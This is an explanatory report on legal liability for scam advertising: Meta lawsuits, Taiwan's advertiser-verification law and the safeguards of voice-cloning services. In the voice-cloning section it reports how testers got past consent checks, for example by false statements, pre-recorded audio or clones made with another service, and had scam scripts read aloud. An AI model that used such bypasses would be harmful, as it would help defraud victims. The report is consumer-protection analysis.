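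The argument that had overcome Section 230, that Meta helped to create the advertisements, now worked against the investors. If Meta did help, their suit was about Meta's own false statements, which had led them to buy shares. The investors replied that the advertisements never mentioned the Chinese company. The *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss for Lack of Jurisdiction* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California holds that this did not matter, because the investors said they would not have joined the groups or bought the shares without the fake endorsements.

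The dismissal allows the investors to try again with a different claim. Goldman doubts that they will bring a federal securities suit, because the complaint would have to meet demanding requirements. On 17 July a judge in the same court gave the same reason for dismissing two similar cases, brought by investors named Daigneau and Irving. Those investors have appealed, according to Mealey's *Investors Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta* (2026).

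This obstacle is specific to securities, so a victim of a scam involving fake concert tickets or health supplements would not face it. It is less clear whether it applies to someone like the retired teacher, who sends money to a fake trading scheme and never owns any real shares. The June order suggests that the bar might apply even when a purchase of listed shares was only imaginary, but the judge didn't have to decide this.

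### Companies that both write and carry advertisements

On the day of the March ruling in Bouck, Seeborg reached the opposite result in Suddeth v. Meta. Financial professionals whose likenesses scammers had used in similar advertisements brought the case, arguing that Meta's systems had spread the advertisements to more people. Seeborg held that Section 230 protected Meta because the targeting tools were neutral and the scammers had chosen to misuse them, as Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* explains.

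The Suddeth plaintiffs continued their case, and Meta again invoked Section 230 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*). At an August hearing, the judge called Meta's arguments "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*.

| Case | What the plaintiffs say Meta did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forrest | Shaped the final version of fake cryptocurrency advertisements that impersonated a businessman | A judge let the case proceed in 2024 |
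| Bouck | Used AI to generate text and images for fake investment advertisements | Survived Section 230 in March 2026; dismissed under securities law in June |
| Suddeth | Spread fake advertisements to more users | Section 230 barred the claims in March 2026; Meta sought dismissal again in August |
| Daigneau and Irving | Helped to create, improve and target fake investment advertisements | Dismissed under securities law in July 2026; appeals filed |

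If a scammer uploads a synthetic video of a famous investor to a social media platform, and made it with another company's software, the reasoning in Suddeth protects the platform even if its algorithm shows the video to the people most likely to fall for it. If the platform's own AI adds the words "guaranteed weekly income", the reasoning in Bouck makes the platform partly responsible for the advertisement. A person who clicks on the advertisement would need the platform's records to find out who wrote which parts.

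This matters to any company that sells advertising space and offers generative AI tools for making the ads. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at Katten, warn that Section 230 may no longer protect platforms' AI-generated advertising if other courts agree with Seeborg. Those courts may not agree, as Goldman called the rulings in Bouck and Forrest outliers, according to Pape (2026) in *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout*.

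It is also unclear how much help from a platform would count. Inventing a promise of high returns clearly adds to the deception, while changing an advertisement's background colour probably doesn't. Much of what modern advertising tools do lies in between. In Forrest, the judge thought adjusting an advertisement's appearance to attract more attention might be enough.

As a way to reduce fraud, the Bouck theory has a weakness similar to that of the American chip card shift. A platform could escape liability by stopping its AI from writing financial claims, and still carry the same scam in words the scammer wrote elsewhere. This restriction would be worthwhile because it would deny scammers free help, but it might reduce losses only slightly, since scammers can get convincing text from many other AI tools.

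### Suits by users, a county and a state

In September 2026 three users from Florida, Georgia and Illinois sued Meta in San Francisco over cryptocurrency scams. MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams* (2026) reports that advertisements led them to WhatsApp groups, where scammers persuaded them to send money or cryptocurrency. The balances they saw were fake, and they could not withdraw anything. They accuse Meta of taking part in creating, placing and targeting the advertisements. The law that ended Bouck seems less likely to block their suit, because they describe transfers to digital wallets and not purchases of listed shares.

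Section 230 remains a likely defence. Meta has also used it against a suit by the Consumer Federation of America, which published Winters' report on AI scams. The group says that Meta claims broader immunity than the law gives, according to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026). MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026) reports that in June another federal judge dismissed a suit over fraudulent property advertisements on Facebook.

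Governments may have a better chance of winning than private victims. Santa Clara County in California sued Meta in May 2026, and on 22 October Rhode Island became the first state to bring such a case. *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, from the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, sets out two main allegations under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act: that Meta told the public it had strong protections against scams while deliberately ignoring the scams, and that it helped to create, refine and target the advertisements.

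The first allegation concerns Meta's own statements, so it avoids some of the difficulty with Section 230. It also does not depend on a contract with each user. The targeting claim is more vulnerable if the state court follows the reasoning in Suddeth.

Rhode Island is suing Meta for allegedly tolerating scam advertisements. The state wants a civil penalty for each violation, repayment to consumers, Meta's profits from the scams and an order requiring Meta to change its practices (Horwitz and Paul, 2026, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*). Meta calls the suit unfounded and says it removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in the past year and expanded its checks on advertisers.

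Two cases unrelated to scams show that state lawsuits can cost Meta far more than the $1 billion in fines it had expected for scam advertisements. The day before Rhode Island sued, a New Mexico judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion after a jury found that it had misled consumers about privacy. In August Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by nearly all the states that it had designed its platforms to be addictive.

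*Rhode Island scam-ad suit adds to Meta's legal bill* (Owens, 2026) describes insurers as keeping their distance from Meta. The price of insuring the company's debt reached a record after the New Mexico penalty. That price reflects investors' fear that Meta will default, so it is weak evidence about scam claims in particular. If liability insurers also refuse to cover these claims, Meta would pay more of any award itself, which would give it a stronger reason to prevent scams.

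### The SCAM Act

Congress could require platforms to prevent scam advertisements without waiting for the courts. In February 2026 Senators Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, and Bernie Moreno, a Republican, introduced the Safeguarding Consumers from Advertising Misconduct Act, or SCAM Act. It would require platforms to take reasonable steps against fraudulent advertisements, and the FTC and the states would enforce that duty, according to Gallego's office. A matching House bill followed a week later. *Meuser, Correa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Crack Down on Predatory Online Scammers* (2026), from Representative Dan Meuser's office, lists cloned voices among the scams the bill is meant to address.

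According to Consumer Reports, which supports the bill, it would make platforms verify advertisers' identities and set up a process for reviewing reports of fraud. Verification might involve government identity documents and business records. The law firm Fox Rothschild's *Congress Targets Scam Ads on Social Platforms* points out that the bill regulates the sale of advertisements rather than what users say, to avoid a conflict with Section 230.

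These are fault-based duties, closer to Australia's framework than to Britain's refunds. They would apply whether a scammer wrote the advertisement by hand, used the platform's AI or used another company's.

### Has the threat of litigation changed what Meta spends?

The internal documents show that Meta took legal risk seriously. In 2025 it gave scams the highest possible score in a ranking of its regulatory, legal, reputational and financial risks. But it concentrated its efforts on countries where it expected regulators to act soon.

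In Japan, Meta feared a law that would force it to verify all advertisers. Staff worked out which words and celebrity names people used to find scams in the Ad Library, Meta's public database of advertisements. They repeated those searches and deleted the scams they found, which made the platform look cleaner to regulators than it was. Stone denied that this was misleading, saying the advertisements disappeared from the platform too. Japan did not introduce the law.

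Verified advertisers accounted for 55% of Meta's advertising revenue in 2024 and 70% by December 2025, according to the documents and Stone. Verifying every advertiser would have cost an estimated $2 billion or so plus lost sales, and Meta chose to do it only where the law required it, as in Taiwan. In November 2025 Meta said that users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

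Meta has not published figures showing how much the lawsuits have increased its spending on prevention. The fall in user reports began well before the March ruling and the suits by Santa Clara County and Rhode Island. The 159 million removals are a poor measure of effort, because the number also rises when scammers submit more advertisements. Meta has told investors that its work against illicit advertising reduces its revenue and will continue to, but this does not show how much of that work is due to lawsuits rather than to regulators, users and honest advertisers.

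Private litigation has probably had little effect so far, because Meta has been winning and the sums at stake are small for a company of its size. If the Bouck investors had recovered the whole $300 million, Meta would have lost the equivalent of about 16 days of revenue from its highest-risk scam advertisements. State lawsuits could be a stronger threat, especially after the New Mexico award, but Rhode Island's is less than two months old.

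## Taiwan's law on scam advertisements

Taiwan is one of the few places where Meta has to verify every advertiser, and Taiwanese law can also make a platform compensate the victims of a scam advertisement. In Meta's own tests in Taiwan and Singapore, verification immediately cut scam advertisements by as much as 29%, but the blocked advertisements kept running in other countries. There is no public record of a platform paying a Taiwanese victim.

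### What platforms must do

The Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, which took effect on 31 July 2024, applies to large platforms that sell advertising space. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *一定規模之網路廣告平臺計算基準* defines "large" partly as having monthly Taiwanese visitors that exceed 5% of the population. The first list of these platforms named Google, Meta, TikTok and LY Corporation, which runs the messaging app LINE, according to the law firm Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*. The duties and fines below come from the text published by 總統府 (2024), Taiwan's presidential office, except for the 24-hour limit, which the ministry set. NT$1 million is about US$32,000.

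| Duty | Ordinary fine | Maximum in serious cases |
|---|---|---|
| Verify who places an advertisement and who pays for it | NT$200,000 to NT$5 million | NT$25 million |
| Disclose both in the advertisement | NT$200,000 to NT$5 million | NT$25 million |
| Label any image of a person made with deepfake or AI tools | NT$200,000 to NT$5 million | NT$25 million |
| Remove or block a scam advertisement within 24 hours of an official notice | NT$500,000 to NT$10 million | NT$100 million |
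| Suspend the scammer's account when the police order it | NT$500,000 to NT$10 million | NT$100 million |

To verify an advertiser remotely, a platform collects an identity document and confirms it with a second check, such as a one-time password or a match with a bank account. It can also use a live video call, but must guard against pre-recorded and simulated faces, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *網路廣告平臺業者驗證身分技術方式及詐欺防制計畫透明度報告格式內容*. Verification and disclosure became compulsory on 1 January 2025.

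The labelling duty is harder to enforce because platforms rely partly on advertisers to declare their use of AI, which scammers have no reason to do. In 三立新聞網's *涉違詐防條例挨罰千萬 Meta：逾99%時限內處置完成*, Meta said that it labels advertisements made or heavily edited with its own AI tools, and those in which it detects standard signals from other companies' tools. A scammer could avoid the label by using an open-weight model that adds no such signal. In October 2026 the ministry was still pressing platforms to label AI images clearly, and an official said Google was moving faster than Meta, according to Newtalk新聞's *數發部擬推3機制 促Meta等平台落實AI生成影像標示* (2026).

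### When a platform must pay a victim

Under Article 32, a platform that knows an advertisement is a scam, or clearly involves one, must remove it, give the advertiser's details to the police and suspend the account. If it does not, it is jointly liable, with the advertiser and whoever paid for the advertisement, for the losses of people who believed it. A victim could therefore claim the whole loss from the platform.

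Suppose the retired teacher lives in Taiwan and loses NT$1 million after clicking on an advertisement with an AI-generated video of a famous investor. The police notify the platform about the advertisement on Monday morning.

| What the platform did | When the teacher clicked | Ordinary fine | Platform's liability to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified the advertiser, removed the advertisement on Monday evening | Monday noon | None | None |
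| Never verified the advertiser, removed the advertisement on Monday evening | Monday noon | NT$200,000 to NT$5 million | None |
| Verified the advertiser, left the advertisement up | Wednesday | NT$500,000 to NT$10 million | NT$1 million, jointly with the scammer |

A platform can be fined for failing to verify an advertiser, but that failure doesn't trigger Article 32. As with the EU's recourse clause, the platform's liability for losses depends on what it did after it learned of the scam. Taiwan's rule is broader in that the teacher can claim directly from the platform, whereas the EU clause compensates only banks, which usually owe victims nothing for fake investment schemes. The Article doesn't specify whether a platform that removes an advertisement late also owes money to people who clicked on it before the deadline.

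The Act makes suing cheaper for victims. They don't have to pay court fees when they file, and a group with similar claims can choose one member to sue for all of them. The Act also protects platforms from damages claims over the fraud measures it requires. This gives platforms a reason to remove too much, and if they suspend an honest advertiser's account by mistake, the advertiser may have no remedy.

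No ministry notice or press report describes a platform paying a victim under Article 32, although a settlement or court ruling could have gone unreported. Perhaps few victims qualify. Meta says it dealt with more than 99% of the links reported to it within 24 hours, and someone defrauded through one of the remaining links would need to know when Meta received the notice and when the advertisement came down.

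Opposition legislators complain that Meta uses its subsidiary's separate legal status to avoid responsibility. They want the law to require platforms to open a Taiwanese branch that would share the liability, according to 三立新聞網's *詐騙2年狂撈1643億！藍營批Meta賺黑心錢 曝數發部每案「平均罰3.1萬」*.

### Why Meta complied

In 2023 scammers were using the names of people such as Jensen Huang, the head of chip company Nvidia, in fake investment advertisements, Taipei Times (2023) reported. Taiwan's parliament first ordered platforms to verify only advertisers of financial products. Meta asked for and got more time, but didn't fix the problem to the government's satisfaction, according to a Reuters report based on Meta's internal documents and republished by Carrier Management (2025). The government then extended verification to all advertisers.

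Meta's staff wrote that Taiwanese officials had threatened to fine the company $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. The staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's profit in Taiwan, so leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta then hurried to verify advertisers before the deadline.

The $180,000 is slightly more than the Act's ordinary maximum fine for failing to verify, NT$5 million or about $160,000, but the staff's conclusion is plausible with either figure. They estimated that 18% of Meta's advertising in Taiwan, worth $342 million a year, broke the company's rules on false advertising or banned products, which implies total advertising revenue there of about $1.9 billion a year. At $180,000 each, fines on 1,900 advertisements would equal Meta's annual revenue from all the rule-breaking ones, and fines on fewer than 11,000 would equal its annual advertising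 revenue in Taiwan.

Taiwan's fine rises with the number of advertisements, so Meta could not treat it as a fixed cost of doing business, as it could with the fines it expected elsewhere.

In other countries, Meta's staff followed what they called a "playbook" for delaying such rules. The plan was to offer regulators a voluntary scheme about a year before expected regulation, extend checks to "new and risky" advertisers six months later, and ask for more time if verification became compulsory anyway. A Meta lobbyist reported that negotiations in Hong Kong had removed a requirement to verify financial advertisers. Stone, Meta's spokesman, denied that the company had tried to stall or weaken regulation. He said that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside more effective tools.

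### How much did scam advertising fall?

The 29% figure comes from Meta's own tests and is the best available estimate of the effect of verification alone. It is the top of a range, and Reuters did not report the lower results or how Meta ran the tests.

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs gave Reuters much larger figures, saying that stricter regulation over the past year had cut the rate of investment scam advertisements by 96% and of scam advertisements impersonating someone by 94%. These two categories were the government's main targets, while Meta's figure seems to cover scam advertisements more generally. The ministry's figures also reflect the combined effect of several measures, including an AI system it built to scan advertisements on Meta's platforms and a website where the public could report scams. If both sets of figures covered the same advertisements, verification would account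 for less than a third of the fall.

Meta's documents also suggest why verification had only a modest effect. Advertisers in Taiwan who had submitted their details still produced half as much problematic advertising as unverified ones. A scammer can presumably pay someone else to pass the check, much as criminals recruit people to open mule accounts. The comparison can't show that verification makes advertisers behave better, because dishonest advertisers are less likely to submit their details.

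Scammers are still trying to advertise in Taiwan. *Meta最新數據公開！2026年主動下架 310萬詐騙廣告* (蘇, 2026) reports that Meta removed more than 3.1 million scam advertisements there between January and mid-July 2026 and disabled over 40,000 advertising accounts. That is roughly 16,000 advertisements a day, well over a year after verification began. This doesn't disprove the ministry's figures, because Meta may have caught many of these advertisements before anyone saw them.

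### Blocked in Taiwan, shown elsewhere

Scammers often target several countries with one advertisement. If Meta blocks an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its software shows the advertisement more often in the other countries. A document from March 2025 described the revenue as "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries" and added that the harm would move too.

Suppose a scammer pays $900 for advertisements, split equally among Taiwan, Japan and Thailand. Meta blocks the scammer in Taiwan, and its software shifts the spending to $450 each in Japan and Thailand. Taiwan's figures show a complete success, but Meta still earns $900 and people in the other two countries see 50% more of the scam. Not all real cases are this extreme, but Reuters reports that Meta recovered much of the revenue it lost.

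This is stronger evidence of displacement than there is for Britain, because Meta could watch the same advertisements move. The displacement is also unusual in that the scammer doesn't need to find a new method or even notice that Taiwan has changed its law, because the platform's software moves the advertisement automatically. Meta's staff concluded that verification would relocate scams unless the company enforced it globally. A briefing note prepared for Zuckerberg warned that regulators in the countries receiving the extra scams would probably then crack down too. Stone could not say whether Zuckerberg received it.

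A platform could prevent much of this by refusing to show an advertisement anywhere until the advertiser had passed the check required by any country it had chosen. This would hurt some honest businesses, such as a Japanese shop that had added Taiwan to its list without much thought, but they could verify themselves or remove Taiwan.

### What it would cost to verify everyone

Verifying all its advertisers worldwide would cost Meta roughly $2 billion, though Reuters doesn't say whether that is a one-time or annual cost. Meta estimated that it could also lose up to 4.8% of its total revenue, or up to $7.9 billion a year based on its 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. A company that verifies advertisers for Google quoted Meta at least $20 per advertiser, which one document described as too expensive. Stone said that Meta turned the company down because its process was too slow, regardless of cost.

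Besides the cost, Meta's managers worried that requiring everyone to be verified would reduce its income from a verification badge and customer support, which it sells to businesses for up to $349.99 a month. Verification apparently posed no serious practical difficulty, since the documents indicate that Meta could introduce it in any country in under six weeks. Google began verifying its advertisers in 2020 and said in 2025 that it had covered more than 90% of them.

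Advertisers that Meta had not verified brought in about 45% of its revenue in 2024. In the worst case, Meta expected to lose 4.8% of its total revenue, so it would keep almost nine-tenths of the money from these advertisers. The loss would also be less than half of the 10% of revenue that Meta had linked to scams and banned goods. Its staff apparently expected much of this advertising to continue after verification, which fits the modest effect in the tests.

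Liability for losses in only a few countries could cause the same displacement as Taiwan's law. Meta's staff thought such liability could cost the company $9.3 billion in Europe and Britain. If that were an annual figure and verification reduced it by 29%, Meta would save $2.7 billion a year, much less than the $7.9 billion it might lose by verifying advertisers worldwide. Meta would do better to verify only those who advertise in Europe and Britain, or to find a more effective measure.

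Meta considered verifying everyone voluntarily. In November 2024 staff proposed announcing this as a goal, partly so that the company could set its own timetable and definitions. They planned the announcement for the first half of 2025, postponed it and then cancelled it. The documents contain no explanation.

### Fines so far

The fines so far have been far smaller than those threatened. The ministry issued the first penalties under the Act in May 2025, when it fined Meta NT$500,000 for each of two Facebook advertisements that didn't disclose who had placed and paid for them (Taipei Times, 2025). Over the whole year, it fined Meta about $590,000 for four violations, an amount Meta earns from advertising in Taiwan in about three hours.

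According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs, Taipei's city government sent Meta a formal notice every day or two from May 2025 and twice asked the ministry to fine Meta for missing the 24-hour deadline. In August 2026 the ministry fined Meta NT$5 million twice on the same day, once over the labelling of AI-generated images and once over its handling of scam advertisements.

Even Meta's 99% success rate could justify much larger penalties. If Meta removed 1% of 10,000 reported links late, the fines for those 100 links would total NT$50 million at the ordinary minimum of NT$500,000 each. Opposition legislators complained in September that fines averaged only NT$31,000 a case. That is well below the minimum for a single violation, so the average must include many cases that did not lead to a fine.

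The deadline may still have sped up removal. Consumer groups in 13 European countries reported nearly 900 suspect advertisements to Meta, TikTok and Google between December 2025 and March 2026, and the platforms removed only 27%, according to 凤凰网科技's *欧盟初步认定Meta诈骗广告防控违规* (2026). But a notice from the Taiwanese police carries more authority than a complaint from a consumer group, and the platforms may have considered some of the European advertisements lawful.

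### Which part of the law worked?

The threat of fines best explains why Meta began verifying advertisers, because its staff compared the potential fines with its profits shortly before it complied. The fines it has paid are too small to explain much of its decision. Verification reduced scam advertising by up to 29% in Meta's tests.

There is hardly any evidence that liability to victims contributed. Reuters' account of Meta's calculations in Taiwan mentions fines but not compensation. The possibility of lawsuits may have encouraged Meta to remove reported advertisements quickly, but missing the deadline also risked a fine, so the two effects are hard to separate. Taiwan is therefore a good test of compulsory verification backed by large fines, but not of making platforms pay for losses.

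Government action probably explains part of the larger fall that the ministry reports. Officials search for scams themselves and share what they find with platforms, which use the reports to train their detection systems. The same Act also raised prison sentences for large frauds, made telephone companies check customers' identities more carefully and gave banks more power to stop suspicious transactions. In December 2025 parliament increased the penalties again and allowed prosecutors and courts to have suspected accounts flagged (Taipei Times, 2025). These measures could reduce losses even if they had no effect on advertisements.

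### Fewer advertisements, but how much less money lost?

Victims in Taiwan lost NT$164.3 billion (about $5.2 billion) to scams over two years, according to government figures that the opposition legislators cited in September 2026. These losses averaged about as much per hour as the two August fines combined. The legislators chose the total to attack the government, and there is no comparable total from before the Act, so it doesn't show whether losses rose or fell. But losses remained very large while investment scam advertisements, by the ministry's count, almost disappeared.

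Losses could easily fall by a smaller percentage than scam advertisements do. If half of all losses began with an advertisement and each advertisement caused the same loss, removing 29% of them would reduce total losses by about 15%. The reduction would be smaller if the blocked scammers were the least skilled, or if they switched to contacting victims by telephone or private message.

The Act's rules on advertising do little about private messages, where fake advisers ask for the money. LINE, for example, plans to apply AI labels at first only to public content such as advertisements, because its one-to-one and group chats are private.

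## Safeguards and legal exposure of voice-cloning companies

Rules for advertising platforms do little about a scammer who telephones a victim with a cloned voice. The company that supplied the clone could have intervened before the call. But when the product-testing organisation Consumer Reports tried six voice-cloning services in 2025, four copied a voice from an existing recording after the user did little more than tick a box. In the United States and Europe, someone who loses money to such a call has no clear legal way to recover it from the company that cloned the voice.

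### How a service clones a voice

A user gives a voice-cloning service some account details, a recording of the voice and something for the clone to say. The software measures the features that make the voice recognisable, such as pitch, accent and rhythm, and generates new speech that has them. On Speechify, a user uploads 5 to 60 seconds of audio, types any text and downloads the result as a sound file, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026). The cheapest plan that includes cloning costs $19 a month, though the group says Speechify charges for a full year up front.

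Newer software converts live speech, so a scammer can hold a conversation in someone else's voice. The security firm NCC Group wrote in September 2025 that this takes little money or technical skill. Senator Maggie Hassan quoted NCC Group's study in letters to voice-cloning companies, and the Joint Economic Committee (2026) published the letters.

Voice cloning also has many honest uses. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, testimony for Consumer Reports, Brookman (2025) mentions audio editing, film dubbing and automatic narration. Any safeguard takes some time or money from people who use cloning for these purposes.

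### Where a company could intervene

| Safeguard | What it could stop | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the speaker consents | Cloning a stranger's voice from a social media video | Ready-made voices; consent statements spoken by another service's clone |
| Identity and payment checks | Anonymous accounts, and banned users who sign up again | Stolen identities and cards; people paid to open accounts |
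| Blocked voices | Fake endorsements by celebrities and politicians | Private people, such as a victim's grandchild |
| Monitoring of scripts | Obvious requests for bail money or gift cards | Scripts that sound ordinary |
| Watermarks | Nothing directly, but they help others to recognise synthetic audio | Audio from software that adds no watermark |
| Logs that link each clip to an account | Further scams from an account after the first complaint | Clips that nobody can match to a company |

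A consent check is probably the most useful of these safeguards against family-emergency scam calls. The service displays a new sentence, which the person whose voice is being cloned must read aloud. Software then checks that the words match the sentence and that the voice matches the sample. A scammer who has only a grandchild's social media videos would fail this check, unless they could use another service with weaker checks to generate the sentence in the grandchild's voice.

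Consent checks also don't help when the scammer only needs to sound like a plausible stranger, such as a bank employee or a new romantic partner. ElevenLabs, one of the companies Hassan wrote to, offers thousands of ready-made voices, including "hundreds of high quality flirty AI voices".

ElevenLabs also keeps a list of "no-go voices", public figures whose voices users may not clone. Such a list can stop fake celebrity endorsements, but it doesn't stop scammers from cloning the voice of a victim's grandchild. Scammers may also switch to people who are not on it, as they did after Singapore ordered Meta to protect named officials.

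Monitoring scripts is harder because scams are presumably a tiny share of what users generate. Suppose users make a million clips a day and 100 are for scams. A filter that catches 90% of the scam clips and wrongly flags 1% of the others would stop 90 scam clips and interrupt about 10,000 honest requests, including some from novelists and film-makers. The company could ask only the flagged users for identification, which would annoy fewer people than checking everyone. Live conversion has no written script, so the company would have to transcribe the speech and interrupt the call.

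A watermark is a pattern in the audio that software can detect but listeners normally can't hear. It is most useful after a scam, when it can show which company's software made a recording. The company's logs can then show which account was used. But victims rarely record the call, and a poor telephone line may damage the pattern. If a company had to pay for every scam linked to its watermark, it would have a reason to leave the watermark out, unless the law required one.

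### Six services and one recording

Consumer Reports' test, published in March 2025, used existing audio of one of its employees, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). This was realistic because a scammer would usually start with a recording too. The table combines IT Brew's account with one from NBC Miami.

| Service | Consent check | How to get past it | Price of a clone |
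|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Tick a box, or make a similar statement | Make a false statement | $5 |
| Lovo | Same | Same | Free |
| PlayHT | Same | Same | Free |
| Speechify | Same | Same | Free |
| Resemble AI | Record the voice in real time | Play a recording from a computer | $1 |
| Descript | Record a specific consent statement | Produce the statement with another service's clone | Free |

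Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concludes that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked new users only for a name and an email address, according to JikGuard's *Most AI voice cloning tools aren't safe from scammers, Consumer Reports finds*. Consumer Reports wanted them to collect credit card details as well, so that investigators could trace a fraudulent clip to a customer. Descript had the best consent check of the six, but it would therefore have had little information about a customer who got past it.

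Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* points out that the sample was small, that some of the information came from the companies themselves, and that not all of them replied to questions. The test shows that copying a voice without permission was easy, but not how often scammers used these services. In an earlier investigation, in 2024, the news organisation Proof similarly found that most of the eight cloning platforms it examined made little or no attempt to check consent.

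### Speechify a year later

In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America asked the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate Speechify. Students at UCLA's law school had tested the service for the group and prepared the complaint.

Since the Consumer Reports test, Speechify had apparently begun telling users on its website to read a script aloud. But the students found that the software did not compare the recording with the script. It accepted a pre-recorded clip of different words, and users could skip the step by uploading a file. Signing up still required only an email address.

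The students then gave the software scripts from known scams. One demanded a $1.45 parcel fee, another came from someone posing as a boss who urgently needed five $100 gift cards, and a third threatened criminal charges over unpaid tax. In the last, a crying grandchild begged for $5,000 in bail money and asked the grandmother not to tell the parents. Speechify's voices read all of them without a warning. The students also cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech.

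The group was building a case against Speechify, so it had a reason to look for failures, but others could easily repeat its tests. The script-reading step is a useful warning for legislators, because a law that only required a consent step might lead companies to add one that doesn't work.

In her letters, Hassan asked for information that outsiders can't get by testing. She asked ElevenLabs how many users it had banned for scams, how many forbidden clones it had caught before and after generating them, and how often its block on "no-go voices" succeeded. The companies' records could show what share of attempts a check stops, whereas a tester who gets past it shows only that it can fail.

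### Can listeners or software detect a clone?

Safeguards at the source matter more because people mostly can't recognise cloned voices. In a study that Hassan cites, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid played real and cloned voices to listeners. About 80% of the time, the listeners thought that a clone and the real speaker were the same person. They correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. The listeners knew they were in a study, and a grandparent who thinks a child is in jail will probably do worse.

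This also makes it hard to tell which scams used AI. Hassan describes a New York man who went to prison for helping to steal about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families. The victims said the callers had used AI to imitate their relatives. The victims may well be right, but a frightened person could also mistake a human mimic for a relative. A victim seeking money from a voice-cloning company would therefore need stronger evidence than their memory of how the caller sounded.

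Software can also mistake a cloned voice for a real one. Hassan's letters cite press reports of cloned voices getting past the voice recognition that some banks use to identify customers. A voice-cloning company should find it easier to recognise clips it generated itself, because it can watermark them or keep copies. Hassan asked ElevenLabs whether it has a tool that does this and whether the public can use it.

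### The FTC's impersonation rule

The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024) took effect on 1 April 2024. It covers a scammer who pretends to be a tax official or a bank, but not one who pretends to be a grandchild. The FTC proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals, partly because of voice cloning.

The FTC also proposed to cover suppliers, who would break the rule if they provided goods or services "with knowledge or reason to know" that someone would use them for unlawful impersonation. Its typical example was a person who makes fake tax agents' badges for sale, according to the law firm note *FTC Targets AI and Potentially More in Impersonation Fraud Rulemaking*. Voice-cloning services have many honest uses, unlike fake badges, which have almost none, so the effect on AI companies would have depended on what counts as a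 "reason to know". A company that ignores a detailed complaint about an account plainly has reason to know, but it is less clear that a company does just because it knows that some of its customers are probably scammers.

Industry groups objected to the supplier provision (Federal Register, 2024). The Consumer Technology Association and TechNet questioned whether it would force companies to police misuse of their products and would discourage new ones. The Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technology, said the FTC had not identified any supplier that passed on a false statement, a step the group thought the law required. TechFreedom, a think tank, asked whether the rule would apply to AI tools that Section 230 protects.

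The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz disputed the FTC's statement that the change would impose no compliance costs. The objection had merit, since the rule would hardly improve companies' safeguards if they spent nothing to comply. The firm nevertheless supported the ban on impersonating individuals, as did the Software & Information Industry Association.

In December 2024 the FTC decided not to proceed with the supplier provision "at this time", and limited a hearing planned for January 2025 to the impersonation of individuals. Consumer Reports' *Petition to the FTC and state Attorneys General* (2025) urged the FTC to finish the rule and hold companies responsible when they "knowingly facilitate fraud". This standard is narrower than the FTC's proposal, which also covered companies that had reason to know. The FTC's *Regulatory Agenda* for 2026 still lists the impersonation rule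 among its current rulemakings but doesn't explain what the agency plans to change.

In December 2025 the FTC also set aside an order against the AI company Rytr. The order had required Rytr to stop selling a tool that could write fake customer reviews, on the theory that Rytr supplied the means for deception. *The AI Deception Machine* (Winters, 2026) cites a law firm's analysis that the decision limits this kind of liability. An FTC case against a voice-cloning company on the same theory therefore looks less likely than it did in 2024.

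### Does Section 230 protect generated speech?

The Consumer Federation of America argues that Section 230 doesn't protect Speechify, because the user supplies only a short voice sample and some text while Speechify's software creates the speech. The group relies on three appeals court decisions about other kinds of service. In one, the court let a case proceed over a Snapchat filter that displayed users' speed and allegedly encouraged dangerous driving, because the claim concerned the product's design.

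The opposite argument is that the scammer writes the lie and the software only reads it out. The judge in the Meta advertising cases distinguished AI that wrote false promises from neutral tools that only spread them. A cloned voice falls between the two. The words "I've been arrested" come from the scammer, but a grandmother believes them because of the voice, which the company's software generated. That seems to favour the victim, but a court could still decide that the tool was neutral because it would read harmless text in the same voice.

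The group also notes that Section 230 lets states enforce laws "consistent with this section", but this argument is weaker because the next sentence of the statute bars liability under inconsistent state laws. A court would therefore still have to decide whether Speechify or its user provided the speech.

A victim who overcame a voice-cloning company's Section 230 defence would still need a law that made the company responsible, proof that its software produced the voice, and proof that the missing safeguard would have prevented the loss. The company could argue that the scammer would have used another service. American negligence law also often denies compensation to people who had no dealings with the defendant and whose only loss is financial.

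There is no well-known case in which a court has ordered a voice-cloning company, or any other model provider, to compensate a scam victim. A company could have settled such a claim confidentially.

### Who paid for the Biden robocall

In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire residents received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary election. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, fined the political consultant behind the calls, Steven Kramer, $6 million. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million to settle the FCC's case against it.

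Both penalties concerned the telephone number more than the voice. Kramer had made the calls display a false number, and Lingo had vouched for the number without checking it properly. American law already had rules against both. No equivalent rule required the voice-cloning company to check whether Biden had consented, and the FCC did not penalize the company.

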